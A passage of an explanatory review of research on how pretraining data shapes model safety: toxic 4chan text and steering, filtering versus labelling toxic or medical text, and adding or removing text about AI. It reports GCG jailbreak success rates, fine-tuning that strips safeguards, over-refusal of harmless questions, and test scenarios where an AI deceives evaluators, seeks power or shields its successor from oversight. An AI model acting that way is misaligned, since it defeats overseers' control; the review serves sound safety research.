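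To see how well the models represented toxicity, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of Olmo-1B's 384 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Each probe classified ToxiGen statements as toxic or benign, with labels based on human ratings. Average accuracy was 0.67 to 1.18 points higher (95 percent confidence interval) in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data than in the model trained with none. The gain is small, but the 4chan model also had more heads with very high accuracy, and steering uses only the most accurate heads.

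The researchers also listed the 50 tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the 4chan model. The counting is subjective, and both lists include names of groups, such as "Gay" in one and "Jews" in the other. The direction may partly represent the targets of abuse rather than abuse itself. If so, steering away from it could also make a model avoid mentioning these groups, which the researchers didn't test.

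### Steering and post-training

The main treatment was inference-time intervention, a method Kenneth Li and others introduced in 2023 to make models more truthful. It changes activations as the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. A probe on each attention head identifies a direction in the head's activations that corresponds to toxicity. The researchers picked the 30 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted those heads' activations away from toxicity at each new token. They tested three steering strengths. Stronger steering removes more toxicity but is more likely to damage the model's other abilities.

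They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output, supervised fine-tuning, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), the preference-training method that talkie's makers used. The table compares the models trained with no 4chan data and with 10 percent 4chan data. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and come from Perspective API, which rated the models' continuations of 3,000 prompts from each test. Loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

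| Treatment | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
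| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model before treatment but less toxic after every treatment, though the gap after supervised fine-tuning was only about 2 points. The best share of 4chan data was roughly 10%. Above that, toxicity under steering rose again but stayed below the clean model's.

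Strong steering damaged the 4chan model more. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, while the clean model's rose from 2.60 to 2.88. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, rose from about 14 to 25 in the 4chan model and from about 13 to 18 in the clean one. This fits poorly with the entanglement theory, because if the 4chan data had given toxicity a direction that overlapped less with other features, steering along it should have done less damage. However, the same nominal strength may have amounted to stronger steering in the 4chan model, since it also removed more toxicity there.

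Comparing the models at a similar loss is fairer. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model still does much better, scoring 16.3 at a loss of 2.65, while the clean model only got down to 19.8 at a loss of 2.88. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage mostly disappears under heavier steering, with the 4chan model scoring 14.3 at a loss of 2.85 and the clean model 13.3 at 2.88. Li and colleagues write that the weakly steered 4chan model beat all the baselines at detoxification, but the strongly steered clean model did better on this test.

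DPO cut the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 13.0 but barely changed the clean model's. This is the most convincing result because the two models' losses after DPO were almost the same, and because developers use preference training on real assistants much more than steering.

The researchers also attacked the models with GCG, a program that searches for a string of text that will make a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80 percent of requests for the clean model and 82 percent for the 4chan model. With strong steering, the rates fell to 46 percent for the clean model and 38.5 percent for the 4chan model. The gap between the steered models is 15 requests out of 200, which could be chance. A model with a loss of 3.23 may also fail to give harmful help partly because it writes badly.

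### What filtering does to detection

Li's team built on a finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering out toxic text makes a model worse at recognising it. Longpre's team scored every document in C4 with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on three public datasets to detect toxic text. The last two columns give the change relative to a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

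| Filter | Text kept | Recognition of toxicity | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the least toxic documents | 92% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Remove scores above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Remove scores above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Remove scores above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Remove pages with blocklisted words | 79% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

Even the strictest filter reduced the model's ability to detect toxicity only a little compared with the toxic output it prevented. Most of the loss was on DynaHate, a set of hateful statements collected to be hard for classifiers. The detection score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 on DynaHate's last round, and from 91.1 to 90.2 on ToxiGen. Fine-tuning on labelled examples did not make up for what the filter removed.

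Longpre's team started from a version of C4 without the blocklist in the last row, but C4's original makers used it. So the "clean" text in the 4chan experiment had probably already lost many of the pages from which a model could learn about toxicity.

Longpre and colleagues did not try to detoxify their models after pretraining. A developer who plans to release a base model could reasonably choose a strict filter based on their table. The 4chan experiment suggests this choice may be wrong for a developer who plans to run preference training afterwards.

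### Labelling harmful text

A developer can also keep harmful text in the training data and label it. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of label in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*. They split a corpus of 339 billion tokens into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. About 4 percent scored 0.5 or more, and about 35 percent scored below 0.1. Their first method, MEDA, puts a score such as "toxicity: 0.5" before a sample, and their second, INST, uses a sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." They left samples that scored between 0.1 and 0.5 unlabelled, along with some of the clearly toxic and clearly harmless ones, so that the model also learned from text without labels.

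When the model is in use, the developer puts the non-toxic label in front of each prompt. Averaged over four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, INST lowered the chance of at least one toxic completion in 25 tries by 61 percent. Filtering lowered it by 17 percent, even though the researchers replaced the removed samples with harmless ones to keep the amount of text the same. Without the label in the prompt, INST's reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, making it smaller than filtering's. INST also slightly improved the models' detection of offensive text.

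Li and colleagues got mixed results when they tried both methods on Olmo-1B. INST lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0, almost as well as weak steering did on the 4chan model, but it only lowered the score on RealToxicityPrompts, where it had originally done so well, from 31.2 to 30.1. If Li's team applied the labels to C4 alone, there was probably too little toxic text for the model to learn what the labels meant.

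Another approach includes toxic text in the training data but does not train the model to write it. Normally a model learns to predict every token in a document. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) do not train the model to predict the toxic tokens, but still train it to predict the harmless ones that come after them. To do that well, the model must use the content of the toxic passage. Their models became better at recognising toxic content without producing more of it. They also suggest the method for copyrighted text, but it would not make a corpus permissioned, because the developer still uses the text for training.

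### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues combined labels with rewriting. They scored web text for harm from 0 to 5 and had Llama 3.1 rewrite passages that scored 1 to 3 so that the text explained the danger or the history. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child. They turned passages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which someone politely refuses a harmful request. They then used those dialogues to make "moral education" articles about why such requests are harmful.

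They also scattered a special marker through harmful passages, at about 5 percent of positions. The model learns to predict the marker near harmful text, and developers can use those predictions to steer it. As the model generates text, a search procedure keeps several possible continuations, checks how likely the marker is to come next in each, and discards the half where it is most likely.

The researchers pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of the data, gave them all safety training, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests. From the third row on, each data version adds to the one above it.

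| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten passages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Markers added, with the search procedure | about 8% |

Removing all the harmful text made the model 5 points less safe. This result supports Li's theory with a different kind of harm. The larger gains further down the table are weaker evidence, because a model that has read thousands of refusals may simply have learned to refuse.

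Directly after safety training, all the models refused nearly everything. Differences appeared only after unrelated fine-tuning on the mathematics exercises had weakened that training. A developer who tests an assistant right after post-training could therefore miss an effect of the corpus. The timing of the markers also mattered. When the researchers introduced them only during fine-tuning, about 30 percent of harmful requests succeeded.

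The results from Maini and colleagues suggest that adding warnings and rewriting text, as PleIAs did with Common Corpus, may be more promising than deleting it, though much of the text PleIAs treated came from old print rather than modern web pages.

### Later tests and objections

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 4chan experiment, at any scale. The closest later test is *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as *Safety Pretraining*. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models for 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and markers at the start, after 20 percent of training, after 60 percent, or never. Under ordinary sampling, the base model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe, and starting after 20 or 60 percent worked best. The search procedure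 worked best when the markers were present from the start.

The result for safe text is weaker support for Li's theory than it appears, because the model trained only on safe text also never saw the refusals. The probe results fit the theory more closely. The earlier the special data entered training, the more easily a linear probe could separate harmful from safe text, especially when the data included markers. In this case, labelled and rewritten text gave the model a clear concept of harm without raw abuse.

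O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Ignorance* that the theory covers only some kinds of harm. They removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge. But when they tested the filtered models from *Safety Pretraining*, these did not consistently resist such attacks better than unfiltered models. They suggest that exposure to bad text may help a model control tendencies such as rudeness or compliance, which don't require exact knowledge. A model never trained on dangerous facts, however, has little to reveal. This would also fit the opposite result for medical text, where removal improved control.

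Two other studies are evidence against the idea that a model needs toxic text. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports tests on very small models trained on a corpus in which 3.4 percent of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced social bias and slightly lowered performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by as much but didn't reduce bias to the same degree, so the toxicity itself seems to have mattered. Having a Llama model rewrite the toxic sentences reduced bias surprisingly little, possibly because the rewrites carried Llama's own biases. The study's result matches Li's for untreated models, but it measured bias during pretraining and so doesn't show how toxic text affects later correction.

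The other is *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with a penalty for predicting toxic tokens. It reports that these models had very low toxicity and no detectable toxicity direction. A clear internal concept of toxicity may help with steering, but it isn't the only way to get a model with low toxicity.

### From 4chan to permissioned text

If permissioned text contains little abuse, then going by the 4chan experiment, a model trained on it should be fairly polite at first and hard to improve further. Some evidence supports the premise. Prabhumoye and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of samples were toxic in each of Wikipedia, GitHub, StackExchange, arXiv papers and biomedical abstracts. Comma's corpus consists largely of text like this. The highest rate, 18 percent, was in a collection of unpublished modern novels, which a permissioned corpus would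 mostly lack.

The second part is much less certain. Li and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of clean text, and their best model's training data included only about 2 billion tokens from 4chan. Comma's shorter run used 1 trillion tokens. If 0.2 percent of those were toxic, Comma was trained on as much toxic text as that model, although it made up a far smaller share of the data. The share and amount of toxic text rose together in the experiment, so we can't tell which matters. If it is the amount, a large permissioned corpus may already contain enough.

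The kind of toxic text probably matters too. 4chan is modern and extreme, with abuse in nearly every thread. The toxic part of Common Corpus is mostly old newspapers and books that express prejudice in respectable language. A model trained on them might learn to recognise racism in an editorial but not in a joke.

The clean part of Li's mixture was also web text, including many blogs, reviews and arguments between strangers. A permissioned corpus lacks much of that text as well as the abuse. Its models might be harder to correct for reasons the experiment did not test, or easier, if ordinary web text contains patterns that preference training has to undo. The study measured only toxicity, and Li and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for other traits. There is therefore no basis yet for expecting a corpus with more flattery or lies to produce a model that is easier to make honest.

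A developer acting on this result could not add 4chan to a permissioned corpus, because the people who post there don't attach open licences. Labelling toxic text already collected is more practical. PleIAs has scores for two million passages and a classifier that can score the rest, so it could start each passage with a plain statement of its prejudice, as INST does. Comma's builders could do the same with any toxic passages their screening found, instead of dropping them.

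Testing this would take fairly little compute, since each of Li's models took less than 12 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors. Researchers could train small models on Comma's corpus as it is, with toxic text added, and with the same amount of polite conversation added instead, then give all three the same preference training. They would need a new toxicity classifier, since Perspective API is about to close, and they should test the models again after unrelated fine-tuning.

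## Medical text removed from training: can a model learn to refuse what it does not know?

Models trained on some 4chan posts were easier to make polite than models trained on none, which suggests that developers should not remove text about things they later want a model to avoid. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, one of talkie's makers, tested this concern by removing medical text from pretraining and then training the models to refuse medical questions. With one filtering method, the model learned to refuse better than a model trained on the unfiltered text. They chose what to remove from FineWeb-Edu, a web corpus, by its content, so the experiment offers no direct evidence about licences.

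Medicine is a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Developers want models that can help with biology research but not with weapons. The models here, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, are too weak to test on anything dangerous, but they can learn some medicine. Rathi and Radford counted symptoms, treatments, drugs, physiology and disease as medicine, but not psychiatry, public health or pregnancy. Of the neighbouring subjects, they most wanted to keep biology.

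### Whole documents or single tokens

Developers usually filter by document, removing each page that a classifier scores above some threshold. But medical content is spread thinly across the web. Only about 23 percent of the documents in this corpus contained no medical tokens. The document classifier marked 18 percent of documents as medical, and only half of the tokens in those were medical. A document filter therefore discards a lot of non-medical text and still leaves medical remarks in pages about other subjects.

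Rathi and Radford needed labels for single tokens in order to filter by token. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept. They found 600 features related to medicine in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated even one, so that the filter would catch all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They used these labels to train a classifier small enough to run on the whole corpus. It reads text in both directions because the words after "virus" may show whether the subject is medicine or computing.

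They then tried two treatments for the marked tokens. Suppose the classifier has marked "inserted the catheter" in the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and went to lunch". In ordinary training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it, and every prediction error adjusts the weights. With loss masking, the model still gets the whole sentence as input, but its errors on the three marked words don't adjust the weights. It is still trained to predict "and went to lunch" from the text before it, including the words about the catheter. Token removal also ignores errors on the marked words, but it replaces each of them with a placeholder, so the model never sees the word "catheter" unless the classifier missed it somewhere.

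In both cases, training minimises the same quantity:

loss = −Σ m(t) × log p(t)

Here m(t) is 0 if token *t* is medical and 1 otherwise, and p(t) is the probability the model assigned to *t* given the earlier tokens. The treatments differ only in whether those earlier tokens include medical words.

### What the filtered models lost

Rathi and Radford express the damage as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = C(filtered) / C(unfiltered)

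The slowdown is the computation used to train the filtered model divided by the computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, it was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal. The slowdown grew with model size under both methods.

The larger figure is probably rough. When developers scale text in proportion to model size, as here, computation grows with about the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model took roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 implies a comparison with an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series, so the number presumably comes from extending a trend line. Even if it is imprecise, token removal clearly did far more damage to medical ability than document filtering.

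On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not fall, but token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores. Rathi and Radford also trained 521-million-parameter models on text with 3 to 50 percent of the tokens removed. When both methods reduced performance in medicine equally, token filtering consistently reduced performance in biology less than document filtering did.

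An independent version of the experiment makes this advantage look less certain. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with both kinds of filter. Token filtering hurt the models about twice as much as document filtering did on medical questions, but it did the same on biology questions. The paper compared only one strength of each filter at each model size, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it does suggest that a filter can hurt performance in a neighbouring subject more than "slightly".

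After ordinary chat training, and before any training to refuse, all the filtered models still answered health questions. Their answers were often wrong, and those from the token-filtered models were often rambling or repetitive. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained with token removal answered that both are characterised by "a lack of heat". The token-filtered models' answers were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. Galactica had a similar problem with its invented papers. If a developer removes a subject and does nothing else, the model still answers questions about it after losing the true answers, so it becomes less honest about that subject.

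### Training the models to refuse

Before training any refusals, Rathi and Radford checked whether a filtered model could still recognise medical text. They trained linear probes on each model's activations to separate medical tokens from others. Token filtering made the probes less accurate for small models, but the gap closed as the models grew.

For the main test, the researchers fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models that had already had chat training, to teach them to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The training data paired questions from HealthSearchQA, a collection of health questions that people often type into search engines, with a one-sentence refusal. It paired general requests from a dataset called Alpaca with normal answers. The researchers repeated the training with three random seeds and tested the models on held-out requests from both sets, using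 Claude Sonnet 4 to judge which replies were refusals.

The model trained with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general requests. The model trained with loss masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering did worst, because it refused general requests almost as often as health questions. The evidence therefore supports Rathi and Radford's claim that token filtering makes alignment easier, but only for token removal, not for loss masking.

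They also repeated the experiment with a single refusal symbol instead of a sentence. Token removal was again well ahead, and loss masking matched the unfiltered model. Document filtering was only slightly behind this time and led to few refusals of general requests. The phrasing of the refusals may therefore have contributed as much to its earlier failure as the missing text did.

Their explanation is that the model learns to separate tokens it was trained on from tokens it wasn't. It can detect that "thrombus" is an unfamiliar word without understanding thrombosis, and refusing when the words are unfamiliar is an easy rule to learn. Toxic text lacks this signal because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless sentences.

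This explanation would also account for the differences between the filters, although the paper doesn't apply it that way. After token removal, medical words are new to the model. After loss masking, the model has read them many times without learning to write them. A document filter leaves them scattered through the pages it keeps, so they are a much weaker sign that a text is about medicine.

If the model only detects that a text is unfamiliar, it should be bad at telling one unfamiliar subject from another. Rathi and Radford tested this by training probes on 61-million-parameter models to distinguish neurology papers from papers on infectious disease. The probes did substantially worse on the token-filtered models than on the unfiltered model or the one trained with document filtering. A developer would therefore struggle to make a token-filtered model refuse questions about infections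 while answering questions about the brain, though its answers about the brain would be of little use anyway.

I would not read too much into the doubled refusal rate.

The unfiltered model had learned in chat training to answer health questions and had to unlearn this, while the filtered models had much less useful knowledge to answer with instead of refusing. A model that refuses questions because they contain unfamiliar words could also refuse harmless questions about unusual subjects, such as falconry or Finnish grammar. General requests like Alpaca's would probably not reveal these mistaken refusals.

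### A larger model without text on biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, a larger study closer to the real concern, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8 to 9 percent of documents. They trained slightly longer on the remaining text to keep the number of tokens equal, so the amount of training did not affect the comparison. Filtering lowered the average score on questions about the removed subject from about 40 percent to 30 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Average scores on general tests barely changed.

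The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training did. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, and people who download open models often adapt them to their own documents. When O'Brien's team fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia text, the filtered ones still lacked the removed knowledge, but a safeguard added after training quickly stopped working.

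This resistance has limits. Glarou and Jaggi found that their filtered models needed very little medical text to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model. Predicting articles is easier than answering exam questions, which may be why the two results look so different. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much in absolute terms.

Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, help explain why lost knowledge can come back with little retraining. They trained chess models on complete games but excluded replies to check from the training loss, a form of loss masking. A 64-million-parameter model trained this way put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for a fully trained model. But it had learned most of what it needed to choose among the legal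 replies from the rest of chess. Its top choice among them was the move actually played 64 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the fully trained model and 30 percent by chance.

Once the missing training signal was restored, the chess models reached a set level of skill with less than 1 percent of the data that a new model needed, not counting a short warm-up. The amount of data needed fell further as the models improved. A 7-billion-parameter model that had seen very little of the programming language Rust recovered similarly. Filtering therefore delays the learning of an ability, and models that are better at everything else need less data to catch up.

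A developer can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Although filtering had removed this knowledge from O'Brien's models, they did well on questions about the subject when given a passage containing the answer. This is a weakness when filtering is meant as a safeguard, so the researchers recommend combining it with other defences. But the same ability helps a permissioned model with an accidental gap, which can work from supplied passages as PleIAs' small retrieval models do.

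The *Deep Ignorance* models had no instruction training, so they don't show whether a larger filtered model would learn to refuse as readily as Rathi and Radford's did.

### Recognising a topic and judging a tone

The medical results seem to contradict the toxicity results, in which removing text made a model worse at recognising toxicity and harder to correct. The explanation may be that a model only has to recognise that a question looks medical to refuse it, but to stay polite it has to tell a demeaning remark from a joke, a quotation or a complaint that uses the same words. Nobody appears to have tested both parts of this hypothesis in the same models.

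It is close to the distinction that O'Brien and colleagues draw between precise knowledge and tendencies such as rudeness. The filtered *Safety Pretraining* model they tested resisted fine-tuning little better than an unfiltered model, and it was much easier to get it to comply with harmful requests by using a prompt full of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, though the report probably relies on some of the same experiments.

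Some evidence also comes from post-training. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on about 25,000 examples. They then looked for the examples that caused seven of its behaviors, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of a question and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10 or 25 percent of examples that seemed most responsible and retrained the model. For most of the behaviors, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The model kept telling users that their feelings were valid, even though only about 0.2 percent of the examples used that kind of wording.

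Removing the right examples reduced refusal, but not the other habits. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had learned most of those habits earlier in training, as parts of a general assistant character. Their experiment only roughly approximated full post-training and left the pretraining text unchanged, but it suggests that deleting flattering examples may not be enough to remove sycophancy.

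A rival explanation, which deserves at least as much attention, is that the trouble may come from coarse filters and have little to do with tone. The main toxicity experiments added or removed whole documents, and document filtering also went badly in the main medical test. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues succeeded with high-risk data by essentially applying loss masking to toxic passages, which gives this explanation some support.

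Researchers could separate the two explanations by training four models, each with either medical or toxic text removed, by document or by token. They would train each model in the same way to refuse medical questions and avoid toxic replies, then compare all four with an unfiltered model. If tone is the problem, the model trained without toxic tokens should be hard to correct, but if coarse filtering is the problem, it should do about as well as the model trained without medical tokens. Scoring slurs separately from politely worded contempt would also help. Slurs are distinctive words, so a model might learn to avoid them as easily as it learns to refuse a medical question, while polite contempt should remain hard to avoid.

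### Licences as a coarse filter

Licence selection is coarser than either of these filters, because it usually accepts or rejects whole sources. It also ignores subject matter, so it removes subjects only by accident, and it is hard to predict which ones. The Common Pile, for example, has a large collection of openly licensed medical articles, even though much medical text is under copyright. Rathi and Radford took the medical articles for their relearning tests from it, as did Glarou and Jaggi. The Common Pile is more likely to be short of patients' writing about their own illnesses, for the same reason that it has few personal blogs.

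Such gaps are unlikely to give a model as clear a signal as token removal did. A model trained on medical papers but few patients' accounts still learns the vocabulary and misses only some of the ways people use it. If Rathi and Radford's explanation is right, nothing in a patient's question would be unfamiliar enough to trigger a refusal, and the model would probably answer with misplaced confidence. Nobody has tested this on a permissioned model.

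If Marosi and Antal's results carry over, a developer may need only a modest amount of newly licensed text to fill a gap in a capable permissioned model. The developer has to find the gap first, which requires a searchable record of the corpus, however the text is licensed.

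## Text about AI removed or added: effects on misaligned choices

Training a model without text about AI might change its behavior in every conversation, not only in those about AI, because developers usually tell an assistant that it is an AI. A base model can learn how an AI behaves only from its training text. If that text is full of machines that deceive people and resist being switched off, the model may imitate them. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment.

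In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters on web text that differed in what it contained about AI. They wanted to see how this text changes the alignment prior, the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model shows when asked to play a given role. They chose the text by its content rather than its licence, so their results don't directly measure the effect of licensing.

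### Four versions of the training text

The team pretrained each model on 500 billion tokens from DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and then midtrained it on 50 billion tokens in a shorter stage with longer and better documents. The midtraining text included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to familiarize the models with the format of the later test. The baseline model trained on ordinary text in both stages, and the team reused the unfiltered checkpoint from *Deep Ignorance* for its pretraining.

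For the filtered model, the team used a blocklist to remove text about AI. They dropped any document that named a rogue machine from fiction such as Skynet or HAL 9000, an AI company, an AI safety organisation, or a technical term such as "large language model". They also dropped documents that mentioned a robot or similar machine along with a hostile word such as "kills" or "manipulates". The list flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining text and 7.9 percent of the midtraining text, which the team replaced by repeating documents that had passed. They preferred false alarms to misses, so the list also flagged a lot of harmless text, including a podcast transcript that mostly advertises a networking course.

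For the other two models, the team kept all the web text and added synthetic documents, which made up about 1 percent of the total. Each document describes an AI in a difficult position, what it chose to do and why it rejected the alternative. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. Language models such as GPT-5 Mini wrote the documents as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters, film summaries and science fiction passages.

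### A test with two choices

The test has 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from essays, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. They cover subjects including deception, power-seeking, deliberate underperformance and sycophancy. The main results pool all the subjects, so they can't show the effect on sycophancy alone.

In one scenario, the AI has to design its successor. It can make the successor sincerely adopt the goals the developers specified, although the AI's own preferences may then disappear. Or it can make the successor loyal to the AI's goals but obedient in appearance to evaluators. In most scenarios, the misaligned choice offers the AI something useful, such as survival, resources or freedom from oversight.

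The score is the percentage of misaligned choices, so guessing would give 50 percent. The team averaged over four wordings of each prompt, with the two options in both orders. For each of the 2,671 questions based on essays and podcasts ("matched" in the table), they had generated about 2,800 good documents and a similar number of bad ones. They generated none for the 1,503 questions based on the textbook ("held-out"). The final models have been post-trained and were given a prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

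| Training text | Base, matched | Base, held-out | Final, matched | Final, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad examples added | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Good examples added | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |

### Base models

Before post-training, removing text about AI lowered the rate of misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent on the matched questions, and adding good examples lowered it to 9 percent. Both changes also lowered the rate on the held-out questions. Adding bad examples raised the rate to 51 percent on the matched questions but made no difference on the held-out ones.

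At 45 percent, the unfiltered model was close to tossing a coin, which is not the same as having a strong inclination to misbehave. It was also the model most prone to choosing an option because of its position. If a model picks by position on a fraction *b* of questions and makes misaligned choices at a rate *r* on the rest, then averaging over both orders gives

observed rate = b × 50% + (1 − b) × r

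Even if position decided 40 percent of the unfiltered model's answers, *r* would still be 41 percent, well above the filtered model's 31 percent. Position bias is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

The results are less clear about which of the removed text mattered. Most of the flagged documents paired a machine with a hostile word, but the most common individual keywords were technical terms such as "machine learning" and "neural networks". The team didn't train a model with a random 9 percent of documents removed, or one with only the hostile portrayals removed. They also trained each model only once, because a full run cost about $35,000. The filtering result is decent evidence that text about AI affects these choices, but it doesn't show that hostile portrayals are the cause.

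### After identical post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training on more than 250,000 pairs of responses. Afterward, the unfiltered model made the misaligned choice on 34 percent of the matched questions, the filtered model on 28 percent and the good-example model on 9 percent. Without the prompt about being helpful, honest and harmless, the figures were 35, 31 and 13 percent. A model's alignment prior can therefore persist through a fairly large amount of post-training.

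But the safety examples in this post-training mostly concerned misuse, such as users asking for dangerous or toxic material, while the test concerns AIs that deceive people or seek power. Tice and colleagues think this mismatch is why post-training didn't improve the good-example model, which got slightly worse without the helpful prompt. If a developer trained directly against deception and power-seeking, the choice of pretraining text might matter much less.

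Other models in the same paper support this suspicion. Ai2's finished OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 models, each with about 7 billion parameters, were trained without the synthetic documents. Given the same helpful prompt, they made misaligned choices on 8 and 13 percent of the matched questions, respectively. They differ from the four experimental models in too many ways for a fair comparison, but a developer can evidently get a low score without adding good examples to pretraining.

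The effect survived further harmless training, with scores staying roughly the same after the team fine-tuned the finished models on another 728 million tokens of coding and multiple-choice exercises. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* had reported that such training returned the unfiltered and bad-example models to their base-model scores. The researchers said they had mostly been "reading tea leaves" and withdrew that finding after a much larger test.

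Good examples did not protect the model against harmful fine-tuning. After training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports tips, all four models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, a problem called emergent misalignment. The good-example model also lost some ability, averaging 45 percent on seven general benchmarks, compared with 49 percent for the unfiltered model and 48 percent for the filtered one.

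### Why the bad-example model improved so much

Surprisingly, the model trained on examples of misaligned AIs ended up making misaligned choices less often than the unfiltered model, 21 percent of the time compared with 34 percent. Tice and colleagues suggest that the 4chan experiment may explain this. A model trained on a lot of text about misaligned AIs may represent misalignment more clearly, which would make it easier for post-training to suppress. The documents also discuss the aligned action that the AI rejected, so they may teach the model to distinguish aligned actions from misaligned ones.

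The team's timing tests complicate this explanation. The team also trained models whose training included the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra 1 billion tokens afterward. All figures are for the matched questions.

| When the model saw the documents | Bad examples, base | Bad examples, final | Good examples, base | Good examples, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8 | 20.9 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
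| Midtraining only | 67.2 | 42.3 | 6.0 | 13.8 |
| After midtraining only | 73.5 | 42.6 | 0.9 | 9.4 |

Adding examples of misalignment late made the base model much worse, and post-training didn't reverse this. If knowing about misalignment were enough to make it easy to correct, late examples should have helped too. Perhaps the model needs to learn the concept early, or needs more examples of it. The experiment can't separate these possibilities, because the model that saw such examples throughout training also saw about ten times as many.

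That model's rate of misaligned choices also fell sharply at the start of midtraining, before any post-training, although the share of bad documents in its training text hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop. Because the result comes from a single run and includes this unexplained drop, it is a poor reason to add stories about treacherous AIs to a corpus.

Labelling bad behaviour in the training text may be safer. In a follow-up that Young describes, researchers midtrained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents in which AIs misbehave only in a special mode, marked by a new token. They report that the misalignment then spread selectively. The token resembles the labels and markers other researchers have used for toxic text.

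### Problems with the test

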